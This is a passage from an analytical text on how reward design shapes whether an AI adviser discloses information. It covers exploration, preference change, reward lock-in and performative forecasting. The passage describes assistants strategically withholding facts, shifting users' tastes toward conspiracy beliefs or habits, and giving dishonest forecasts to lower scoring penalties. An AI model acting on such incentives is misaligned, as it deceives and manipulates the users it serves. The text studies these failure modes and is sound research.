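4. **No direct cost of knowing.** If a fact may cause distress that she can't act on, ask her what she wants to know before the assistant finds out, so that the question itself doesn't give away the answer.

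## When the person is still finding out what she wants

Someone choosing a first career, a neighbourhood or a musical instrument may not know how much she will like an option until she tries it. Suppose her taste is already fixed, so she only has to discover it and advice can't change it. The assistant doesn't know her taste either, but it may know something relevant, such as how much similar people liked each option.

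### Treating her taste as a fact

A share of her utility still makes full disclosure the assistant's best policy if the designer counts her taste, θ, as part of the state. In place of a single action, she now chooses a plan σ, which says what she will do in each round given what she has experienced so far. Her total utility is

U(σ; ω, θ) = Σ u(aₜ, ω, θ), where the sum runs over all rounds t.

The earlier proof for a single decision then applies with plans in place of actions, so an assistant that earns a share of her total does best by telling her everything it knows at the start.

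The argument assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly on both the assistant's message and her own experience. It now also assumes that she plans ahead and picks the best whole plan. The payment has to cover the whole period in which she learns and then uses what she learns.

### Ten rounds with an unfamiliar option

A person chooses between two options in each of ten rounds. Option B always gives her 5. Option A gives her 10 every time if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't, and she learns which after trying it once. The assistant knows whether her chance of liking A is 0.6 or 0.4. The two are equally likely, so without advice she puts her chance at 0.5.

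If she tries A and likes it, she stays with it and gets 100. If she dislikes it, she gets nothing in the first round and a total of 45 from B over the other nine. Trying A is therefore worth 45 + 55p on average, where p is her chance of liking it, while never trying it is worth 50.

Suppose first that she considers only the current round and tries A when indifferent. She then tries A if p is at least 0.5.

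| How she decides | What the assistant does | Total if p is 0.6 | Total if p is 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round at a time | Tells her p | 78 | 50 | 64 |
| One round at a time | Says nothing | 78 | 67 | 72.5 |
| Plans all ten rounds | Tells her p | 78 | 67 | 72.5 |
| Plans all ten rounds | Says nothing | 78 | 67 | 72.5 |

If a short-sighted person gives her assistant a share of her total, the assistant will withhold the figure from her. At p = 0.4, she loses 1 on average by trying A in the first round but gains 18 over the other nine. She ignores that 18 when she decides, but the assistant receives a share of it, so the later rounds work like a commission on her first try of A.

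The assistant can sustain this without committing to it in advance. If she tries A when the assistant says nothing, an assistant that could prove the chance is 0.6 gains nothing by proving it, and one that knows the chance is 0.4 prefers to stay silent.

Explaining why A is worth a try removes the motive to withhold. She gains 5 in every round she counts if she likes A, and loses 5 once if she doesn't. If she counts n rounds, A is worth trying when p is at least 1/(n + 1). This threshold is 1/2 for one round, 1/3 for two and 1/11 for ten, so at p = 0.4 she only has to count two rounds instead of one to try A.

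Once she plans ahead, knowing the figure cannot hurt her. It makes no difference here because she tries A at either chance. If the lower chance were 0.05 instead of 0.4, disclosure would raise her average from 62.9 to 64, because she would know when not to try A.

An explanation may not be enough for someone who understands the plan but won't stick to it. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model a person whose preferences are inconsistent over time and who consumes something with an unknown effect on her future welfare. She may stop learning about that effect even though the information is free. In their model, the outcomes in which she chooses ignorance are better for her present and future selves than learning everything. Such a person might reasonably ask an assistant to withhold the information, which is different from the assistant deciding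 to withhold it without being asked.

### When other people get the benefit

Planning ahead doesn't help if somebody else benefits from what she learns. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) models users who arrive one after another and each choose once between two options. Each option has an unknown payoff that is the same for every user. A platform sees all past results and tries to maximize the average payoff, but it can influence users only through messages.

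In their example, the first option pays between −1 and 5 and the second between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. The first user takes the first option, which is worth 2 on average. If the platform publishes what she got, the second user tries the second option only if that figure is below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries the second option.

Suppose the platform instead keeps the figure to itself and recommends the second option whenever the figure is below 1. A second user who gets this recommendation knows only that the first option pays between −1 and 1, which averages 0, the same as the second option. She is therefore willing to follow it, and the chance that she tries the second option doubles to one in three. The platform can get the third user to try the second option even when the first paid more than 1, because the recommendation may also mean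 that the second user tried it and did well.

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy always uses rising thresholds of this kind. Only a limited number of users have to explore, however many arrive, so the average loss from not being able to order them to explore shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows.

Publishing everything does much worse. Slivkins (2024) shows in *Exploration and Persuasion* that if payoffs are between 0 and 1 and everything is published, the chance that nobody ever tries the second option is at least the difference between the two options' expected payoffs. If users expect 0.6 from the first and 0.5 from the second, that chance is at least 10 percent.

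These users reasonably consider only one round, since each has only one. The platform withholds information from one user for the sake of others. Kremer and colleagues report that Waze, a navigation app, sometimes recommends a route because it lacks information about that route. The conflict disappears if users don't know their place in line, because each then wants whatever is best for the average user, much as a person who plans ahead wants the best total across all rounds.

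An AI assistant that learns from all its users could face the same temptation. Its developer can reward each piece of advice based solely on the outcome for the user who received it, but then promising new options may go untried. Paying people to try them is more open. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a platform with money to spend should spend it all on the second user, the first who might explore.

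Whether withholding works also depends on how people react to it and what else they know. Slivkins shows that, in theory, a bare recommendation works as well as any other message if users update their beliefs correctly and the platform can commit to its policy. But *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) warns that people may dislike recommendations without supporting information, or the idea of being singled out to explore. It proposes showing each user a selection of past results.

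Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, consider users who may have learned past results elsewhere. In one example, the first option pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Each user has an even chance of having seen all past results, and the platform can't tell who has. If the first option turns out to pay more than 0.4, informed users refuse to try the second. The first option is then the only recommendation every user would follow, so the platform never learns about the second. Chakarov and colleagues prove that richer messages can still solve this example, but they construct others in which no message policy works.

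### When the assistant sees only her choices

A person often knows more about her own taste than the platform does, because only she feels how much she enjoyed something. The theory of exploration assumes that the platform has more information, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the person does. In each round, she asks for one of several options, and the assistant decides which one she gets. She sees how good it was, but the assistant sees only her requests. Unlike in the assistance games described earlier, she doesn't know her preferences at the start.

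Chan and colleagues prove that if she most often asks for the option with the best record so far, an assistant can eventually give her the best option almost every time. It keeps giving her every option, but less and less often, and otherwise gives her whatever she has requested most. An assistant that skips this exploration and treats her most frequent request as her settled preference can leave her with a worse option permanently. This happens if her first experience with the better option is unlucky and she stops asking for it.

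They then trained assistants for simulated people choosing among four options over 50 rounds. Each option had its own fixed probability of giving a reward of 1, and otherwise gave 0. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person learns | Assistant trained for this way of learning | Assistant assumes she knows her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
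| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options according to how likely each is to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still prove good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people who followed simple rules. An assistant that assumed the person already knew what she liked did more harm than good for all but one way of learning. An assistant that was wrong about how she learned could also do harm. The person who switches after every failure learns badly on her own, but she gained the most from help, because the assistant could tell from each request exactly how the last option had gone.

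Later work examines how much an assistant can infer from watching someone learn what she likes. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found small examples in which a person still learning her taste reveals more through her behaviour than one who knows it but makes random errors. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, model a recommender that sees only whether one user accepts or rejects each suggestion. She rejects an option only once another is clearly better. The recommender needs roughly ten times as many suggestions to cut the risk of picking the wrong favourite from 10 percent to 1 percent. It would need only about twice as many if it could see how much she enjoyed each one. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) adds that a user's reaction to an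 option is unreliable until she has tried similar ones.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a learner whose average loss from wrong choices shrinks to zero. An observer can predict her best option by naming her latest choice. But even with a long record of her choices, no method can always work out how much she values each option unless the observer assumes more about how she makes errors. An assistant may therefore learn that she prefers one flat to another without learning whether the difference is worth $50 a month to her.

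Asking her what she wants doesn't always help, because she may not know yet. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a poem about an animal and realizes only after seeing a draft about a dog that she wants the poem to be about a pet. If she hasn't yet thought of a cat, she can't answer "what type of pet?" So an assistant shouldn't leave out options just because her early choices or answers suggest she wouldn't like them.

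### When the payment comes too early

A payment that stops before she has used what she learned reflects the loss from trying something new but only part of the benefit. In the ten-round example, an assistant that earns a share of the first n rounds benefits from her trying A only if p is at least 1/(n + 1).

Suppose she plans ahead and believes whatever probability the assistant reports. The table assumes that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

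| Rounds the payment covers | Lowest p at which the assistant wants her to try A | Her average loss over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 |

If she knew that the payment covered only one or two rounds, she would try A despite the advice and lose only 0.2 on average. Otherwise, she may give up on a language course that she would have enjoyed after a difficult first month.

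Kremer and colleagues' model has the same feature. When T − t users are still to come, the highest known payoff v at which it is worth trying the other option satisfies

(T − t) E[max(R₂ − v, 0)] = v − μ₂,

where R₂ is the untried option's payoff and μ₂ its average. The left side is what later users stand to gain and the right side is what the explorer gives up. In their example, v is about 2.6 with nine users to come and 0.9 with one. (Their text says that the cutoff rises as users pass, but the equation makes it fall.)

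An early payment can also encourage disclosure but leave her worse off overall. If she considers only the current round and the assistant earns a share of only the first round, their interests match and it tells her p. Her first round then averages 5.5 instead of 5, but her total averages 64 instead of 72.5.

### Scores that do not depend on her taste

Scoring the assistant on factual forecasts avoids the problem of when to measure her satisfaction. Suppose she is choosing between two flats and doesn't yet know how much noise bothers her. The assistant can forecast whether the street will be louder than 60 decibels at night, how long the commute will take and whether the rent will rise next year. If somebody will check these facts whichever flat she takes, the Brier score makes an honest forecast optimal whatever her taste θ turns out to be, because neither the forecast nor the payment depends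 on θ. She can also reuse the forecasts once she learns how much noise bothers her.

A score computed from her own best decision doesn't have this advantage, because the designer would need to know her utility. A score for the forecast "you will like A" doesn't have it either, because nobody can check the forecast unless she tries A. In the ten-round example, an honest forecast of 0.6 leads a short-sighted person to try A, and the assistant receives an average Brier penalty of 0.24. If it forecasts 0.4 instead, she never tries A and it receives no penalty.

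The assistant can instead forecast what share of other people who take A will say they like it. That share can be observed whatever she does. But people who choose A probably like it more than she would, so the best comparison is with people who were assigned it at random, for example in a trial.

An honest forecast may still keep a short-sighted person from trying A. If she hears that 40 percent of people like her enjoy it, she will stay with B, and scoring the assistant on its forecast gives it no reason to add that trying A once would be worth it.

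## When the advice changes what the person wants

Acting on advice can change a person's tastes. Someone who moves to the countryside for cheaper housing may come to love gardening, and a new parent may stop missing evenings out. This section is about a person who knows what she wants now but will want something else if she follows the advice, rather than one who discovers what she wanted all along.

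### A utility she does not decide by

Suppose a person is choosing between two activities. Activity A is equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth 6 to her if good and 0 if bad. The assistant knows which it is. Activity B is worth 2 to her now, but taking it up would change what she wants, and it would then be worth 9 to her. She knows this and still decides by what she wants today, as a young idealist may turn down a career that would make him care more about money. She therefore takes A if she thinks it has at least a 1/3 chance of being good.

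| What the assistant tells her | Average initial utility | Average later utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Everything | 4 | 7.5 |
| "A is bad" in every bad case and half of the good ones | 3 | 8.25 |
| "A is bad" every time, and she believes it | 2 | 9 |

An assistant rewarded with a share of her initial utility tells her everything. If it is rewarded with a share of her later utility instead, it says "A is bad" in half of the cases in which A is good, because on hearing this she then believes A is good with probability exactly 1/3 and takes B. If she can't see its policy and takes its word, it does even better by always calling A bad. She would then be better off with no adviser, as measured by her initial utility.

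The proof that a share is sufficient assumed that she takes the action that maximizes the rewarded utility, but here she doesn't. By her later utility, A is worth 6p and B is worth 9, where p is her probability that A is good, yet she takes A whenever p is above 1/3. The assistant's payoff therefore falls from 9 to 2 as p passes 1/3, so this payoff fails the test for disclosure. As in the earlier argument with the die, she could get the 8.25 by tossing a coin when she hears that A is good and taking B on heads, but she doesn't want to do that.

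The same gap can arise even when the person's tastes don't change. *Information nudges and self-control* models consumers who give too much weight to the present. The best disclosure for them is a warning to abstain whenever the risk exceeds a cutoff.

If the assistant's reward puts weight w on later utility and 1 − w on initial utility, B is worth 2 + 7w to it. It hides good cases when this exceeds 6, which happens when w is above 4/7. A designer can set w that high by accident. Suppose the person commits to one activity for T days, and the assistant's reward is the sum of what each day is worth to her at the time. The first day counts by her initial tastes and the rest by her later ones, so w is (T − 1)/T. The assistant then tells her everything if she commits for two days, but hides good cases if she commits for three.

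*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect. In its example, a user named Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would want them all the time if an AI system turned him into a believer. The first time the system shows him one, it loses 100 points by his original preferences. Each later time, it gains 100 by his new ones, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step. For cases with one possible, irreversible change of preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove that causing the change always gives the system more total reward over a long enough horizon if the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. They think that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective.

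### Judging by what she wants now

Rewarding the assistant with a share of her initial utility keeps full disclosure its best policy, but only for the current decision. Once she has taken up B, she decides by her new tastes, and an assistant still rewarded by her old utility again has a reason to withhold information. If A is good and B is holding an event she would now love, the assistant gains by not mentioning the event.

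Carroll and colleagues call the general problem reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward from a client who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it on his current preferences may not help, because by then he may want that encouragement. An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also lead him into a life he will hate. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. The assistant would push him into poetry and keep him there.

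Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in across a society. Each assistant keeps a running record of its user's values and pulls her towards that record, while her surroundings pull her towards the values that suit them. If the surroundings change steadily, and social influence and chance play no part, the paper's equations imply that the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind her surroundings by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is the fraction of the gap between record and user that the assistant closes each time it updates the record. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, she falls three times as far behind as she would without the pull. They assume that the pull exists and that one set of values suits each moment best, so the result is an argument for updating the record quickly, not evidence about real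 users.

A developer could reward each piece of advice according to the tastes the user had when she asked for it, and give no credit for her later decisions. The assistant would then gain nothing by making her easier to please next time. But Carroll and colleagues point out that even a system that optimizes only one step ahead may influence people badly. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

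### Judging by what she will want later

Using the person's later utility makes some sense, since she will live with the result and her later views may be wiser. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow a change in moral preferences if the new view is better formed, but perhaps not if the person has merely stopped considering all the information.

Being glad afterwards is weak evidence that a choice was good if the choice itself produced the gladness. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, the child won't face that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and wouldn't exchange it for any other. Few people would see that later love as a reason not to wait, yet an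 adviser rewarded according to Deborah's later utility might lose no reward by keeping quiet about the virus.

Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary case. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her eventual satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. They consider standard RLHF close to maximizing eventual satisfaction, because raters judge a reply only after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

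### Averaging the two

Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should maximize a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. One of his examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. Conservation suits her present values, and police work would frustrate them. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation does today.

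It also requires a common scale for the two selves. In the activity example, the cutoff of 4/7 assumes that a unit of later utility is worth the same as a unit of initial utility. One rule that Pettigrew discusses assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best, which raises the cutoff to 2/3. On the original scale, an assistant with w = 0.6 would hide good cases from her. On the new scale, it would tell her everything, although nothing about her has changed.

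According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people and assumes that their utilities are comparable. Pettigrew suggests a way to put these utilities on a common scale, but according to the entry, it is an open question whether any such comparison succeeds.

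Pettigrew's theory is about how a person should decide, and she may not follow it, which is a further difficulty for an assistant's reward. If she does choose a weight for her future and the assistant's reward uses the same one, full disclosure is again guaranteed to be the assistant's best policy, because she decides by the rewarded utility. In the example, the guarantee fails only if her weight is below 4/7 and the designer's is above it. A designer who puts more weight on her future than she does gives the assistant a reason to overrule her by withholding facts.

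### Asking what she would want if she knew everything

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why there may be no clear answer to what a person would choose with full information. Friedman (2015) quotes the book's two central definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or her sense of herself.

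If full information means all the facts that anyone could tell her, she still prefers a good A to B, and the assistant should tell her everything. If it also includes knowing what B is like from the inside, she can have it only after taking up B, and by then she prefers B. Whether she approves of the assistant's policy also depends on when she is asked. Before taking up B, she would reject hiding half the good cases, because it gives her 3 instead of 4. Afterward she would approve of it, because it gives her 8.25 instead of 7.5. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find that asking whether an intervention makes people better off by their own lights gives no unique answer for transformative choices, since people might be happy either way.

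Some philosophers think Paul overstates how much a person can't know. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what it is like. A person could reasonably look, knowing only that others were glad they did. Paul replies that the person would then not be choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that an authentic choice requires the person to value it herself. Paul proposes that the person instead ask whether she wants to discover who she will become. Agnes Callard objects that this question doesn't help a person choose between two transformations.

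An assistant can tell her what it knows without settling this dispute, because a wish to discover who she will become is part of what she wants now. Suppose this wish adds 3 to the initial value of B. She then takes A only if she is at least 5/6 sure that A is good, and an assistant rewarded with a share of her initial utility still tells her everything.

### Requiring both to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious standard. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these policies, the assistant picks one for which any alternative that is better by one set of preferences is worse by another.

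In the example, doing nothing gives her 3 by either utility. Full disclosure is better by both, giving 4 and 7.5. But hiding half the good cases also meets the standard, giving 3 and 8.25, and no other policy does better by one utility without doing worse by the other. As in the commission example, if she knows the adviser's policy, following its advice is never worse for her than silence by the utility she uses to decide, so the standard gives her initial self very little protection here.

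The standard can also rule out full disclosure. Suppose A is good a quarter of the time. Without advice she takes B, which is worth 2 to her initially and 9 later. Full disclosure raises her initial utility to 3, because she takes A when it is good, but lowers her later utility to 8.25. The adviser can meet the standard only by telling her nothing that would change her choice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their standard often permits only inaction.

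Two of their other standards start from the tastes she would have developed without the assistant. One judges her choice by those tastes, and the other forbids the assistant from shifting her tastes away from them at all. The table also includes a variant that compares each policy with full disclosure instead of with silence.

| Standard | A is good half the time | A is good a quarter of the time |
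|---|---|---|
| Initial utility | Tell everything | Tell everything |
| Later utility | Hide half of the good cases | Say nothing |
| Equal mixture | Tell everything | Tell everything |
| Tastes she would have had without the assistant | Tell everything | Say nothing |
| No effect on her tastes | Say nothing | Say nothing |
| No worse than silence by either utility | Tell everything, or hide up to half of the good cases | Say nothing |
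| No worse than full disclosure by either utility | Tell everything | Tell everything |

Forbidding the assistant to affect her tastes at all gives the strangest result, because it must then let her take A even when it knows that A is bad. If A is good half the time, she would take it without advice and never come to love B. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a less drastic rule that limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. But if the limit allowed only a quarter of users to acquire the new taste, the assistant could warn only half of those for whom A is bad.

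Using full disclosure as the benchmark avoids these results. Full disclosure is best by her initial utility, so any withholding that leaves her worse off by that measure fails the comparison.

### Forecasts of her satisfaction

A designer can avoid choosing a standard by scoring forecasts of facts, as in the choice between two flats, because those scores don't depend on her tastes. Scoring forecasts of how satisfied she will be is riskier, because the forecast itself may affect her satisfaction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper on proper scores explicitly assumed that the forecaster can't influence the event.

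Suppose a person has a 0.6 chance of being satisfied with an activity if the assistant forecasts 0.6. A different forecast, q, raises or lowers her expectations and changes the chance to 0.6 + k(q − 0.6), where k measures how strongly the forecast influences her chance of being satisfied.

| Influence k | Forecast with the lowest penalty | Resulting chance that she is satisfied | Average Brier penalty |
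|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.239 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

At k = 0.5, the assistant gets a lower penalty for telling her she is certain to be satisfied than for giving the honest forecast of 0.6, even though that certain forecast is wrong one time in five. She also ends up happier in this case. But the score rewards certainty in either direction, so it can also leave her worse off. If the honest forecast were 0.4, the assistant would do best by telling her she is certain to be disappointed, and her chance of being satisfied would fall to 0.2.

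*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper score has this weakness in some cases. A forecast counts as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never honest in this sense. For a yes-or-no event, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a score that brings the best report as close to honesty as desired. But the penalty for an error then varies enormously with the probability. The same error might cost a forecaster millions of dollars near 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, such as a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, no score can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty.

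When a forecast can affect the outcome, several different forecasts may also be honest. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and publishing 10, 60 or 90 percent would make the actual chance match the forecast. The average Brier penalty is 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent and 0.24 at 60 percent, so the AI gains by avoiding 60. An AI advising someone about a new job has a similar incentive if she could come to love or hate the job depending on what she expects.

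Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster to match the results of its last forecast, without rewarding it for changing those results. At k = 0.5, a forecast of 1 produces a satisfaction rate of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 produces 0.7, and the forecasts settle at 0.6. The forecaster then has no reason to prefer one honest forecast over another, but which one it reaches may depend on its first forecast. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) instead combines audits with a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes.

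Even if forecasts don't affect her satisfaction directly, the assistant can gain by narrowing her tastes, just as it can gain by steering a patient towards the most predictable option. If she enjoys half of the unfamiliar restaurants she tries and 95 percent of her visits to a familiar one, her satisfaction is easier to predict at the familiar one, so the assistant gains by helping her get into the habit of going there. Tomašev and colleagues cite earlier work warning that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable.

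### Scoring the facts and leaving the valuation to her

These problems suggest that the designer should score the assistant on facts, including facts about how other people's tastes have changed, and let the person decide how much each fact matters. In the example, the assistant would forecast whether A is good and what share of people who took up B came to value it more than a good A. She could then decide by her present tastes, by Pettigrew's average or by her curiosity about who she would become, and the assistant's reward would not depend on which she used.

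Such facts can be measured. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems keep up with changing preferences, researchers repeatedly asked people to rate 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale and to predict their own later ratings. They collected 83,024 ratings and 960 reports of whether a planned event had happened. A designer could use such data to score an assistant's forecast of how often people's priorities shift after a career change. This would avoid the problem of influence only if the people in the data hadn't seen the forecast.

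Pettigrew also relies on evidence about how other people's preferences changed. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out a weakness in such evidence, and the encyclopedia entry illustrates it with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one learns little from the overall figure. An assistant could earn a perfect score for forecasting that figure without ever mentioning the figure for her group, so the designer has to specify in advance which groups the assistant must report on.

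Leaving the valuation to her also lets her present self decide. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can bind himself to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that by the time he receives it he will want his children to have the money. An accurate forecast of that change doesn't make him respect his later self's wishes. The encyclopedia entry describes Edna Ullmann-Margalit's suggestion that people approach such decisions in reversible steps, such as living together before they marry. An assistant can help by estimating how many people who tried a change for a few months could still go back.
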